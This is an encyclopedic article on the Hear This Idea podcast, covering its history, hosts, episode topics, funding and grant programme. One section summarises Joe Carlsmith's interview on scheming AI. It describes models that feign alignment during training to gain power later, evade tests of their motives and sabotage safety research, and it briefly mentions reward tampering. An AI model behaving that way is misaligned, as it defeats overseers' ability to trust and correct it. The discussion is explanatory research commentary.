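# The Hear This Idea podcast and what its hosts have reported about it

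## What Hear This Idea is and how it developed

Hear This Idea is an interview podcast about philosophy, the social sciences, effective altruism and, especially since 2023, the risks from artificial intelligence. Its hosts, Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti, started it as undergraduates at the University of Cambridge. Moorhouse's degree was in philosophy and Righetti's was in economics, according to CJLPA's contributor profile *Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti*. By November 2025 they had released 84 numbered episodes, a trailer and a few bonus recordings.

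The hosts often use several terms when they write about the show. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good for others. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The EA Forum is a website where people in the movement post research, project updates and requests for feedback. Both hosts have used it to promote episodes and collect questions for guests.

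In a normal episode, the hosts question a guest at length about the guest's research or organisation. They originally intended interviews to last an hour. The first four ran from 52 to 85 minutes, and later ones tended to be longer. Every episode of 2024 lasted more than 75 minutes, and a conversation about nuclear war in February 2023 lasted three hours and 41 minutes. Some were shorter, such as the 28-minute interview with the economist Diane Coyle in March 2020. The hosts have occasionally departed from this format with a live recording at a conference or a rebroadcast of someone else's work.

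Each interview has a written companion on the show's website. In the early years this was an article, with links and book recommendations, that people could read instead of listening to the episode. By August 2022 the hosts were also publishing full transcripts, including one linked in the notes to episode 52. The notes to most 2024 episodes mention "links and a transcript" but no article, so the companion seems to have become more of a record of the conversation and less of an essay about it. By then the two hosts no longer made the show alone. On the website they credit a producer, Jason Cotrebil, and thank a helper named Claudia for the transcripts.

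### The start date

Sources disagree by a few weeks about when the show began. The *Hear This Idea* entry in the EA Forum's user-edited wiki gives December 2019 as the launch date and dates Moorhouse and Righetti's introductory piece, *What is Hear This Idea?*, to 2 December. In the podcast's feed, the public file that podcast apps use to list episodes, the introduction appears as a trailer of under two minutes dated 25 January 2020, and Episodes 1 to 4 have the same date. Apple Podcasts lists the show as active from 2020.

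These dates are compatible. The trailer and the first four episodes appeared in the feed within five minutes of one another, as you would expect if the hosts uploaded a batch of finished recordings in one sitting. The January date therefore marks an upload, and the hosts may well have released something before it. Apple's year adds little evidence, since podcast apps take their dates from the feed.

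The wiki's editors may have inferred the launch month from the date of the introduction, which would leave one piece of evidence for December instead of two. That one piece still seems sound. The wiki and the feed date the hosts' interview with the philosopher Peter Singer one day apart (6 and 7 December 2020), so the wiki's dates are at least close where they can be checked.

The best dates are therefore December 2019 for the founding and 25 January 2020 for the first interviews in the present feed. It is less clear whether anyone could hear an interview between those dates. In the introduction, the hosts already write about where their guests "have mainly come from". They also give women's role in the Industrial Revolution as a sample topic, which would suit Victoria Bateman, the economic historian in episode 1. They had presumably recorded some interviews when they wrote this, unless they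 revised the text before uploading it in January.

### From Cambridge research to important problems

The introduction is mostly about Cambridge. Moorhouse and Righetti promised "new thinking from the University of Cambridge and beyond" and presented themselves as two students who thought academics' work deserved to be heard outside the lecture hall. They wanted to reach people who were studying something else or were just curious, and they promised that guests would explain anything technical from the beginning. Guests came mainly from philosophy and the social sciences because those were the hosts' own subjects. The hosts also admitted that they wanted an excuse to talk to interesting people.

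The description does not mention effective altruism, although one of its sample topics, the ethics of future people, is close to longtermist concerns. The first guests fit the description well: two Cambridge economists, a doctoral student working on right-wing populism, and an undergraduate whose dissertation was about gym membership. The first guest from "beyond" was a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, whom the hosts interviewed for episode 5 in February 2020.

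The podcast turned towards effective altruism within months. In April 2020 the hosts spoke to the founder of a student giving campaign, and in June to the co-director of Effective Altruism Cambridge, who explained what the movement was. On 24 July Moorhouse announced four "EA podcast episodes" on the EA Forum, in the earliest post that the forum lists under the show's name. By September he was asking forum users for questions to put to Peter Singer and to Bruce Friedrich of the Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to meat. Righetti made the same request for four more guests between May and July 2021.

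Moorhouse described the show's purpose differently in January 2021, when he introduced a run of episodes on animal advocacy on the forum. His description no longer mentioned Cambridge. He said the show covered new thinking in philosophy, the social sciences and effective altruism, and described it as mostly a way for the two hosts to talk to interesting people in or near the movement, and as a platform for ideas that had not yet entered the movement's core curriculum. This implies a different listener from the student of 2019, who needed no preparation, because ideas from outside a curriculum mainly attract people who already know what is in it.

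Anyone describing a podcast to the EA Forum would naturally emphasize effective altruism, but notes the hosts later wrote for all their listeners also suggest that it had become the show's usual subject. In January 2023, Moorhouse and Righetti released a four-hour conversation with Damon Binder about economic history and physics, and explained that it was a bonus episode because it was "less focused on topics in effective altruism than normal".

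On the third and current version of the website, the hosts describe Hear This Idea as a show about "ideas for solving important problems" and the people who work on them. They define the show by the kind of problem it covers, and their summary names no university, academic discipline or movement. That suits guests who might discuss malaria vaccines one month and indoor air quality the next, as well as listeners who have never heard of effective altruism.

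There is little evidence that the new wording marks a retreat from effective altruism. The podcast's feed uses it as the subtitle but keeps the older wording, which mentions effective altruism, as the main description. Apple Podcasts shows only the older wording. Moorhouse's biography on the EA Forum, where he posts as finm, still calls the show "a podcast about EA", and it mentions a research post at Forethought that he took up after the website's text went up. The hosts seem to describe the show to suit their audience. The change from the first version to the second was more substantial, because the guests changed too.

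### Pace, hiatus and return

The hosts released 20 numbered episodes in 2020, the show's first year, and 37 more over the next two years. Until July 2020 they asked for reviews because they were "just starting out", but the phrase does not appear in the notes to episode 14, from the end of that month. Episode 50, with the complexity scientist Doyne Farmer, came out on 15 July 2022, and twelve days later the hosts marked it with a bonus episode looking back over the show.

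In February 2023 the hosts announced a run of episodes on artificial intelligence for the next few months, and by the end of the year they had added 17 numbered episodes. The pace then dropped to eight episodes in 2024, with a gap of more than four months between March and July, and two in 2025. The first 50 episodes took about two and a half years, and the next 34 took more than three.

Episode 83, an interview with Max Smeets about the obstacles to building cyberweapons, appeared on 13 March 2025. Its notes do not mention an upcoming break, but no new episode followed for seven and a half months. On 1 November 2025, Moorhouse and Righetti returned with episode 84, in which the economist Dean Spears makes the case against a shrinking world population. They told listeners that they were back from a hiatus and still intended to post new episodes, "but less frequently from now".

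The hosts gave no reason for the slowdown, though other work may have contributed. Moorhouse's first article for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, came out on 11 March 2025, two days before episode 83, and two more followed in August. The timing suggests a link but doesn't establish one. The slowdown had begun a year earlier, and there is no comparable evidence for Righetti.

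As of 5 April 2026, episode 84 was still the newest in the feed. The five months without a release are on their own weak evidence that the show has ended, because the previous gap was longer and the hosts had said to expect fewer episodes. Introductions of Moorhouse differ on whether he is still a co-host. The Berkman Klein Center's *Fin Moorhouse*, a speaker's biography for an event at Harvard on 10 April 2026, describes him as a current co-host. In *Will there be an intelligence explosion*, an interview with Moorhouse for another podcast, Toby referred to his time on Hear This Idea as past. The hosts' most recent statement about the show's status is the note to episode 84.

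### The hosts' work and the status of the show

The podcast's website gives out-of-date jobs for the hosts. It lists Righetti as a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, and Moorhouse as a researcher at Longview Philanthropy, which works on grants in related areas. The text probably dates from around 2023, because the hosts write on the same page that they ran a small grants programme "last year", and they announced that programme in 2022. Both have since left those jobs, and Open Philanthropy has changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

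Righetti is now a Senior Research Fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where he leads a team that investigates national security risks from advanced AI systems. His GovAI staff profile lists earlier posts at Open Philanthropy, the UK Office for AI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. In his MATS mentor profile, which was current in June 2026, he says he also collaborates with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and is a senior adviser to the Forecasting Research Institute. He is particularly interested in the misuse of AI in biology.

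Moorhouse also spent time at the Future of Humanity Institute and worked as an assistant to the philosopher Toby Ord before joining Longview. As of 2026, he is a research fellow at Forethought. Forethought's *Fin Moorhouse* includes Hear This Idea in his biography and lists articles he has written with the philosopher William MacAskill and others. He hosts a second podcast, ForeCast, which Forethought produces about its own research.

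ForeCast is part of Moorhouse's job, unlike Hear This Idea. In a footnote to the outdated line about their jobs, the hosts call Hear This Idea "an entirely personal project" with no affiliation to their current employers. Their employers have changed since then, but the hosts have not withdrawn the statement.

The hosts have often interviewed people from the employers that, according to the footnote, have no part in the show. Carl Robichaud, the guest in the long episode on nuclear war, co-led Longview's programme on nuclear weapons, and several guests in 2023 and 2024 worked at Open Philanthropy. Ben Garfinkel came on in May 2023 as acting director of GovAI, where Righetti now works. None of this contradicts the footnote, which identifies who is responsible for the podcast but doesn't cover how well the hosts know their guests. The hosts sometimes volunteer that themselves, as in the notes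 to both of their interviews with the researcher Michael Aird, where they mention that they know him from the Future of Humanity Institute.

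## What the episodes cover

The podcast's feed lists 90 recordings, and 84 of them have episode numbers. The other six are the introduction and five bonus items:

- a discussion of longtermism with the hosts of the podcast Increments (March 2021)
- the hosts' look back after episode 50
- the long conversation with Damon Binder
- a narrated article on AI risk from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in effective altruism (February 2023)
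- an interview from an animal advocacy podcast, How I Learned To Love Shrimp (November 2023)

The last two are entirely other people's work, so the numbered episodes are the better guide to what the hosts chose to ask about.

### Episodes by year and subject

The table gives each numbered episode one subject, based on its title and the topics Moorhouse and Righetti list in its notes. Animal charities come under animals; careers advice, giving and general charity evaluation under effective altruism; and biosecurity, nuclear war and cyberweapons under other catastrophic risks. Two episodes on the semiconductor industry count as AI, because the hosts introduced one as background to their AI series and the other covers the computing power behind recent AI.

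| Main subject | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Other catastrophic risks | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Animals | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Energy and climate | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Global health and economics | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Philosophy | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Effective altruism itself | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
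| Other | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| All numbered episodes | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 8 | 2 | 84 |

Some episodes could be categorized differently. S. J. Beard's interview is under catastrophic risk, but more than twenty minutes of it are about the philosopher Derek Parfit. Rory Stewart's interview, about the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, is under global health and economics but would fit equally well under effective altruism.

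AI became a much more common topic, however the episodes are classified. It was the main subject of one of the first 57 episodes (under 2%) and ten of the last 27 (37%). Counting every episode that lists AI among its topics gives five of the first 57 and 17 of the last 27. Early episode notes were often brief and may leave out some passing mentions of AI, but hardly enough to close that gap.

Much of the increase came from one planned series. Six of the eight episodes between March and June 2023 were about AI. The hosts asked listeners to consider two claims: that AI would probably become transformatively powerful within their lifetimes, and that it could then cause a catastrophe unless people took great care. Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research group Epoch, discussed the evidence for the first claim. Later guests covered AI governance and how an AI might tamper with its own reward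 signal. Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, went through reasons to doubt the standard case for catastrophe.

The hosts had turned to catastrophic risk before they turned to AI. Four of the eight episodes from June to October 2022 were about biosecurity, including one in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and the researcher Jonas Sandbrink discussed dangerous biological research. The last episode mainly about effective altruism, with Dewi Erwan of the training organisation BlueDot Impact, came out in December 2022. The hosts went on interviewing people about causes the movement favours, such as farm animal welfare and malaria vaccines.

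Interviews also grew longer, from a median of 58 minutes for the first ten episodes to 106 for the last ten. The median was already 107 minutes in 2023, when Michael Aird's second interview, on reducing existential risk from AI, took more than three hours.

### The guests and the early mini-series

Fifteen of the 20 episodes in 2020 featured someone from the University of Cambridge or its student groups, compared with only three of 19 in 2021. Peter Singer, who appeared in December 2020, was the most famous guest of the first year, and several more well-known guests appeared the following summer. Jeffrey Sachs, the development economist, argued in July 2021 for reform of the international financial system. Two weeks later Anders Sandberg, a futurist at the Future of Humanity Institute, talked for two and a half hours about subjects including the apparent absence of aliens and the case for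 ending ageing. In September the economist Bryan Caplan discussed open borders, the failings of democracy and whether longtermists should care more about having children.

In 2022 the hosts interviewed Lord Bird, co-founder of the Big Issue, about a parliamentary bill to protect future generations, and the economist Glen Weyl, whom they asked for his impressions of effective altruism and longtermism. In 2023 they spoke to Rory Stewart, a former British cabinet minister, and the former poker champion Liv Boeree. The first episode of 2024 was an interview with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel on digital consciousness. The last guest that year was Tom Kalil, who had worked on technology policy in the Clinton and Obama White Houses.

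Before AI became their largest subject, the hosts ran a mini-series on animal advocacy, from December 2020 to January 2021, that went from ethics to practice. Peter Singer explained speciesism, the view that a being's species can by itself justify giving its interests less weight, and considered whether people should intervene to reduce suffering in the wild. Leah Edgerton and Manja Gärtner of Animal Charity Evaluators described how they compare charities whose results are hard to measure. Bruce Friedrich argued for public spending on research into plant-based and cultivated meat. Sebastian Joy, founder of the food organisation ProVeg, talked about working with meat companies.

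The energy and climate series followed in May and June 2021. Isabelle Boemeke, a fashion model who promotes nuclear power online, discussed why people underrate it. Armond Cohen of the Clean Air Task Force, a climate nonprofit, pointed to parts of Africa and Asia where few organisations worked on climate technology and policy. Matthew Ives, an economist at Oxford, explained solar power's "experience curve", in which costs fall as manufacturers' cumulative output grows. In his EA Forum summary of the series, finm noted that solar had kept getting cheaper faster than naive forecasts predicted. The hosts discussed this unexpectedly fast fall in cost again with Doyne Farmer and Greg Nemet in 2022.

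### Two interviews on AI and economic growth

The first episode mainly about AI, in May 2021, was also about economics. Phil Trammell, a researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, discussed his working paper on the different ways AI might transform the global economy. In September 2024, Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch AI (as Sevilla's group had become known), discussed with the hosts the bolder claim that AI could make growth explosive, meaning many times faster than anything on record.

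A standard textbook model helps to separate the possibilities. Suppose output depends on technology (A), capital such as machines and buildings (K), and labour (L):

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1.

If capital and labour both double while technology stays the same, output doubles too, which economists call constant returns to scale. But investment can add machines but not workers, so each extra machine has fewer people to run it and adds less output than the one before. Lasting growth in output per person therefore has to come from better technology.

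AI could change this picture in at least three ways. As a better tool, it might raise A once, making people richer without permanently speeding up growth. If AI could do every job, investment would in effect produce workers as well as machines, so diminishing returns would disappear and the economy could grow faster, though at a steady rate. If AI also did the research, A would rise along with everything else, and growth could accelerate.

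That third possibility is the increasing-returns argument, which heads the list of topics that Moorhouse and Righetti give for the Besiroglu interview. It relies on the fact that any number of factories can use the same idea at once. Doubling the machines and workers doubles output even with old technology, and if the larger economy also produces better ideas, output more than doubles. In its simplest form, the increase in output per year is

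dY/dt = c × Y^(1+ε),

where c is a constant and ε measures how far returns exceed constant ones. The growth rate is then c × Y^ε, which rises as the economy gets bigger. With ε at 0.5, each doubling of output takes only about 71% as long as the previous one. Taken literally, the equation makes output infinite within a finite time. No real economy could do that, so the useful prediction is that growth speeds up until something runs short.

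The Industrial Revolution came up because some theories explain it with a similar loop, in which more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output, which supported still more people. The loop weakened once richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers could restore it, since a richer economy could build more of them.

The hosts also asked Besiroglu whether AI must automate research to cause rapid growth. In the model above, automating ordinary work can raise the growth rate, but growth keeps accelerating only if technology also improves. They asked whether AI would first run out of power, resources or training data. Any such shortage would eventually end the acceleration, so the dispute is over how much growth comes first. They also brought up regulation, citing nuclear power as a technology that might have spread further without it, and asked what would happen to people's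 incomes if almost all work were automated. In the model, wages could not stay above the cost of an AI that did the same work, so income would go mainly to the owners of capital.

Their last question was why academic economists took so little interest in explosive growth if it was plausible. Their lack of interest is a reason for caution, but it doesn't identify a faulty step in the argument. The hosts' notes list these questions without Besiroglu's answers, so they are better evidence of the hosts' doubts than of how well he defended the claim. Moorhouse has since answered questions on a closely related subject as the guest in Toby's *Will there be an intelligence explosion*.

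### Joe Carlsmith on scheming AI

In March 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who then worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, discussed his report *Scheming AIs*, which examines whether an advanced AI might behave well in training in order to gain power later. The Hear This Idea episode, *Joe Carlsmith on Scheming AI*, includes a machine-generated transcript. The hosts warn that it may contain invented sentences, so it is a more reliable guide to Carlsmith's argument than to his exact words.

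Training makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high score, or reward. Carlsmith's "training saint" wants exactly what the trainers meant to reward. Other models pick up a slightly different goal. For example, a model that learns to collect gold coins in a place where nothing else is gold may end up wanting gold objects in general. A reward-seeker understands the training process and wants the score for its own sake. A schemer also understands the process, but wants the score as a way to gain power later for itself or other AIs.

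Moorhouse compared this to students who cheat, one of whom might be obsessed with grades while another wants the certificate to get a job. Carlsmith accepted the analogy but narrowed his definition of a schemer to exclude a student who wanted good grades only to please their parents, because the grades would not give the student power.

He considers schemers the most dangerous of these models because they would try to pass any test of their motives. Testers can discover that a model wants all gold objects by offering it a gold star, but a schemer would expect the test and leave the star alone. It might also sabotage safety research people had asked it to do, long before it could escape their control.

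To scheme, a model must understand that it is in training and care about something beyond the "episode", the period whose results affect its score. The second condition is puzzling because training doesn't reward caring about anything later. Carlsmith offered two explanations. A model might develop a lasting goal by accident, such as curiosity in a model that does science. Once the model understood that it was in training, it would see that high scores protected the goal, and training would stop correcting the goal. Alternatively, training might turn a short-term goal into a long-term one, because a model with long-term plans has a strong reason to score well.

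Moorhouse doubted the second explanation because training changes a model in small steps, and there might be many incompetent schemers with bad scores between an honest model and a competent schemer. Carlsmith agreed that there might be no path between the two, and called this a source of optimism. But he was reluctant to rule out a path, because training often finds solutions that people don't expect, and evolution has also built intricate structures step by step. He added, as a further difficulty, that if a model wants slightly misshapen gold coins, correcting the shape seems easier than making it want misshapen coins for all time.

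The *counting argument* sets aside the route that training takes and compares the possible results. A training saint needs one rather specific goal. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since power is useful for most of them. If all anyone knows is that a model scores well, and there are many more ways to be a schemer than a saint, then scheming deserves a substantial probability. One precise version starts with μ, a measure of how likely each possible model is before training. If R is the set of models that would earn the observed score and S is the set of schemers, the chance of a schemer is

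μ(S ∩ R) / μ(R).

This assumes that training works like drawing from R at random. Carlsmith preferred a looser version to avoid relying on that assumption, and he admitted that it was unclear exactly what to count.

A serious objection to counting in this way is that, for any set of training data, far more functions memorise the examples and fail on new ones than capture the underlying pattern. Counting would therefore lead us to expect AI models to fail on new examples, yet they often do well. Moorhouse asked whether this meant that little could be learned from such arguments. Carlsmith said it had moved him somewhat against the counting argument, and that people might eventually have to give it up. The episode's page also links to Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which rejects the argument outright.

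Carlsmith replied that something must explain why models generalise so well, and that it might also favour schemers. Many researchers think the explanation is a bias towards simplicity. The *simplicity argument* is that human values are complicated and some goal that motivates scheming is probably simpler, so training may favour it. The argument depends on what "simple" means. If it only means "more probable at the start", the argument is circular. Carlsmith's preferred measure was roughly how many of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) are needed to represent the goal.

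The simplicity argument partly relies on the counting argument, since Carlsmith acknowledged that the main reason to expect a simple scheming goal is that there are so many scheming goals to choose from. Both arguments also assume that the AI has goals and makes plans to achieve them. Without that assumption, he said, scheming would be a very strange result of training a model to be helpful. In his view, experiments would have to settle the question, for instance by checking whether a model trained to collect coins over ten minutes would give some up to get more within the hour.

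### Max Smeets on barriers to cyberweapons

Carlsmith's interview was about what an AI might want. A year later, in March 2025, the hosts asked Max Smeets, a senior researcher at ETH Zurich's Center for Security Studies, why building a capable cyber force is so hard, even for a state, and whether AI could make it much easier.

According to Moorhouse and Righetti, the conversation covered the types of cyber operation a state might launch, how countries came to treat some of them as acceptable, the problems that even elite forces face, and what AI would have to do to change the situation drastically. The third topic matters most. If well-funded government units with skilled staff still struggle, technical knowledge is unlikely to be the only obstacle. A less experienced group would presumably face the same problems with fewer people and weaker institutions. An AI that only supplied information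 would then change less than one that could replace skilled staff or coordinate their work.

The hosts had taken the same approach to biological weapons in December 2023. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, of George Mason University, discussed the origins of the belief that such weapons are easy to make, and why people find it so hard to pass on tacit knowledge, or skill that written instructions can't fully convey. She too considered which advances in technology would worry her. In both cases the danger from AI depends on which barrier it removes, and an answer from 2023 or 2025 can go out of date as AI improves. Righetti now works on such questions at GovAI.

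### Returning guests and the limits of the archive

Four guests came back for a second numbered interview, and their topics changed in the same way as those in the table. Dan Williams discussed political misinformation in 2020 and persuasion in 2024, when the hosts also asked whether AI would improve or worsen people's beliefs. Sevilla first discussed forecasting and the legacy of the slave trade, then trends in machine learning. Aird's first interview was about doing useful research and his second about AI risk. Sandberg's second interview, recorded live at a conference in Cambridge, included the question of whether language models were close to general intelligence.

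The archive is good evidence of which subjects the hosts picked, how much time they gave them and which they came back to, but it contains almost nothing about the audience. The feed gives dates, lengths and file sizes but no download figures, and it cannot show whether an interview changed anyone's career or donations. The notes to a February 2022 episode with Habiba Islam, a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, include a special web address where listeners could apply for free advice. 80,000 Hours could have used it to count the applicants who came from the show, but the feed doesn't include that count.

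## Grants received and grants given

The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) began supporting Moorhouse and Righetti's show in 2021. A year later, the two hosts started a programme of small grants for other people's podcasts, videos and blogs.

The EAIF is one of four funds at EA Funds, which pools donations and has specialist managers decide where they go. The other three support direct work on particular causes, such as animal welfare. According to its *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* page, the EAIF supports projects that might multiply the effect of that work, including research, events, fundraising and introducing more people to the principles of effective altruism. A podcast fits the last of these. Besceli reports in *Marginal funding at EAIF* that the fund made 40 grants worth $1.4 million in 2024, of which $154,800 went to content related to effective altruism.

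### Three grants from the EA Infrastructure Fund

Hear This Idea has received three known grants from the EAIF, totaling about $79,700: $38,200 in 2021, $35,327.50 in January 2023 and $6,196.87 in the third quarter of 2024. EA Funds' *Grants Database*, the official record of such payments, has 1,591 entries for 2017 to 2025. It covers only public grants, so the total is a minimum.

Chi Nguyen, then a guest manager at the fund, evaluated the 2021 application. According to the fund's report on that round, *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021), the money would pay both hosts to run the podcast part-time for a year and cover other costs, mainly an editor and trials of different forms of advertising. The report doesn't include a breakdown of the sum.

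In this description, the managers explain what the money was for but say little about why the fund thought it well spent. They mention Bryan Caplan, Ben Todd and Armond Cohen as past guests but give no audience figure and no estimate of what another year of episodes might achieve. Caplan's interview came out in September 2021, after the decision period had ended, so Nguyen probably wrote the description after the fund had made its decision.

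The managers wrote less than in the previous round because long reports took time away from evaluating applications. Some entries still contain fuller reasoning. For a $5,000 documentary about microCOVID, a project to reduce people's risk of catching COVID-19, Michael Aird described several ways the film could do good and said the movement had somewhat neglected video.

In the round in which the podcast received its grant, the fund accepted 71% of applications, excluding those that were withdrawn or that it rejected at first glance. The managers admitted that this seemed high, but after a quick review they were broadly happy with their decisions. The average grant was about $40,500, slightly more than the podcast received.

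EA Funds published less of its reasoning after that. In *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database* (October 2022), calebp explained that the organisation would rather have its managers evaluate grants than write reports. Each database entry would list the fund, the grantee, the amount and a summary of the project. The EAIF has published some payout reports since, but the latest on its page covers the second quarter of 2024, just before the podcast's most recent grant.

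That grant nevertheless appears on the same page among "featured grants with outstanding outcomes". The EA Infrastructure Fund gives no evidence of any outcome there. The entry lists the amount, the date and a single line describing the grant as ongoing support for a podcast about solving important problems. The other featured grants have similar descriptions of what the money was meant to do. EA Funds also features the podcast's grant on its front page, but Hear This Idea is missing from that page's separate list of grantees' achievements, which includes campaigns against cages for hens and research on language models. The managers may have good private reasons for the label, but the label alone shows only that the fund was pleased enough with the podcast to use it in its publicity.

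### The grant cost of an episode

Roughly estimating the cost per episode requires guessing when the hosts spent the money. The 2021 grant was for one year, and the estimate below assumes they made 18 episodes in that year, as they did in 2022. It also assumes that the January 2023 grant covered 2023, and that the 2024 grant covered July 2024 to the most recent episode, in November 2025.

| Grant | Episodes assumed | Grant money per episode |
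|---|---|---|
| $38,200 (2021) | 18 | $2,120 |
| $35,327.50 (January 2023) | 17 | $2,080 |
| $6,196.87 (third quarter of 2024) | 8 | $770 |
| All three, spread over 2022 to 2025 | 45 | $1,770 |

The last row is lower than the first two partly because it includes a few months that perhaps no grant covered. It also leaves out late 2021, when the hosts may already have been spending the first grant. Including every episode from 2021 would lower the average to about $1,250, which is too low because many of those episodes came out before the grant. About $1,800 is a fair central figure.

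In the same round, Nguyen evaluated an $18,180 grant to Sarah Emminghaus for the first six episodes of a German podcast on effective altruism, or $3,030 per episode. Emminghaus was starting from nothing and needed equipment, so one would expect this figure to be higher than Hear This Idea's.

A Hear This Idea episode presumably cost more than $1,800, because the estimate leaves out any unpaid time from the hosts and any money from other sources, though some of the grant money paid for advertising rather than for producing episodes. Neither the hosts nor the fund has explained the fall to $770. The hosts might have asked for less as their other work grew, or the fund might have offered less.

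### Amplify Creative Grants

Moorhouse and Righetti announced their own programme on 3 October 2022 with Toby Tremlett, an author and podcaster who specialised in media within effective altruism. Tremlett handled the applications and the two hosts gave their opinions. finm, Righetti and Tremlett (2022) explained in *Announcing Amplify creative grants* that a grant of $500 to $10,000 could buy equipment, pay for the creator's time or hire someone such as an audio editor. Grantees would also join a shared online workspace where they could swap advice. Applicants didn't need to be involved in effective altruism, and the form was supposed to take less than an hour.

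The organisers wanted projects about existential risk, urgent global problems or humanity's long-term direction. They were most interested in applicants who had worked out how a podcast might change anything, and they suggested four routes:

- Field building: summarising the work in a young area of research, such as AI alignment or the welfare of wild animals, and inspiring people to do more of it.
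- Advocacy: changing minds in a small but influential audience, such as policymakers or entrepreneurs.
- Information: helping people who already care about a problem to find and digest the research they need to make good decisions.
- Community building: bringing people into a movement, which the organisers thought was perhaps the greatest effect of podcasts like the one from 80,000 Hours.

They were unlikely to fund very general introductions to effective altruism, general community building or anyone who claimed to speak for the movement. This conflicts slightly with the fourth route, so they made an exception for projects with a neglected audience or a new perspective. A Hindi podcast on choosing a career could therefore qualify even though another English one would not.

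The organisers had planned to review applications until 30 November. On 17 October Tremlett advised anyone with an urgent project to apply within two days. On 22 October, less than three weeks after the announcement, they stopped considering new applications because they already had enough good ones to use up the initial funding.

That money came from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* describes how the fund gave independent part-time grant-makers budgets, typically of $250,000 to a few million dollars, to spend at their own discretion within about six months. The organisers didn't name the grant-maker behind Amplify.

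FTX collapsed in November 2022, before any of this money reached the grantees. In a footnote to Hear This Idea's *Amplify grantees*, the hosts explain that they no longer wanted to fund the projects with FTX money and found a new donor with help from the Nonlinear Emergency Fund. Drew Spartz of Nonlinear handled much of the logistics. The new donor, whom the hosts do not name, provided all the money the grantees received. This seems to conflict with a notice on Amplify's application form, which says the programme had "already disbursed" its original funding. The organisers had probably promised the money but not yet paid it out.

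The hosts also give no amounts for individual grants or for the whole programme. They announced eleven grants in March 2023. If each was within the advertised limits, the total was between $5,500 and $110,000.

| Grantees | Project | Known progress |
|---|---|---|
| Laura González Salmerón, Pablo Stafforini and Pablo Melchor | *La bisagra de la historia*, a Spanish interview podcast on major problems of this century | Launched |
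| James Ozden and Amy Odene | *How I Learned to Love Shrimp*, a podcast on animal advocacy | Launched; active in November 2023 |
| Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert | *Bio(un)ethical*, a podcast on bioethics | Launched |
| Jérémy Perret | French audio, text and video about AI safety | Under way in 2023 |
| Akash Wasil | A podcast on AI strategy and governance | Planned in 2023 |
| Ben Yeoh | Studio time for *Ben Yeoh Chats* | Existing show; active in April 2025 |
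| Varun Agrawal | A careers podcast in a mixture of Hindi and English | Planned in 2023 |
| Trevor Martin | A video introduction to forecasting | Planned in 2023 |
| Nathan Barnard | A microphone and software for a social science podcast | Planned in 2023 |
| Madeleine Chang | Time to write a blog on the governance of space | Existing blog |
| Pablo Rosado | *AltruFísica*, a Spanish blog and YouTube channel on science and effective altruism | Existing project |

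Four of the eleven projects were in languages other than English, so the organisers kept their promise to favour neglected audiences. They may have had less success in finding people outside the effective altruism movement. When they announced the programme, a commenter named Elizabeth Cox suggested advertising it to journalism schools and other groups with no connection to the movement. At least three grantees already had some connection to it. Yeoh and Chang both commented under the announcement, and González Salmerón had received money from the EAIF in 2021 to help coordinate the movement's Spanish speakers.

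There is little evidence of what the grants achieved. Moorhouse and Righetti shared an episode of *How I Learned to Love Shrimp* with their own listeners in November 2023, but they had chosen to fund the show, so they were not neutral judges of it. Ben Yeoh Chats was still releasing interviews two years after its grant, but it existed before the grant and might have lasted as long if Yeoh had paid for the studio himself. The hosts have not published whether the five projects still in preparation in 2023 were finished.

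Amplify has not had a second round. On Hear This Idea's *Amplify creative grants* page, the hosts promise to announce one if they plan it, but they introduce the list of grantees by saying that Amplify "was" a small grants programme.

### New shows or established ones?

The day after the announcement, Michaël Trazzi asked whether it would be more cost-effective to persuade shows with large audiences to cover important ideas than to fund new podcasts. Trazzi hosted The Inside View, which the organisers had listed as an example of a good interview podcast. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt. His main example was the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had already interviewed William MacAskill and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

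Trazzi guessed that Fridman reached one to ten million people per episode, and that $20,000 to $100,000 would be enough to get him to interview another suitable guest. A new podcast that received $10,000 might reach between 100 and 10,000 people per episode once it had made ten. The two options can be compared by

listens per dollar = (listeners per episode × number of episodes) / cost.

This gives 10 listens per dollar for Fridman if he charges the most and draws the fewest people, and 500 if he charges the least and draws the most. For the new show it gives between 0.1 and 10, on the generous assumption that each of the first ten episodes does as well as Trazzi expected the tenth to do. On these guesses, a new podcast's best result equals Fridman's worst. The geometric mean, which suits guesses that span a factor of ten or more, is about 71 listens per dollar for Fridman and one for the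 new show.

Amplify alone could not have done much with this advice. Its largest grant was half of Trazzi's lowest price for one Fridman episode, and even $110,000 would have bought between one and five episodes. But the argument would apply equally to a larger funder, and to the EAIF's support for Hear This Idea. At $1,800 per episode, the show would need 18,000 listens per episode to match Trazzi's worst case for Fridman, and nearly 130,000 to match the middle case.

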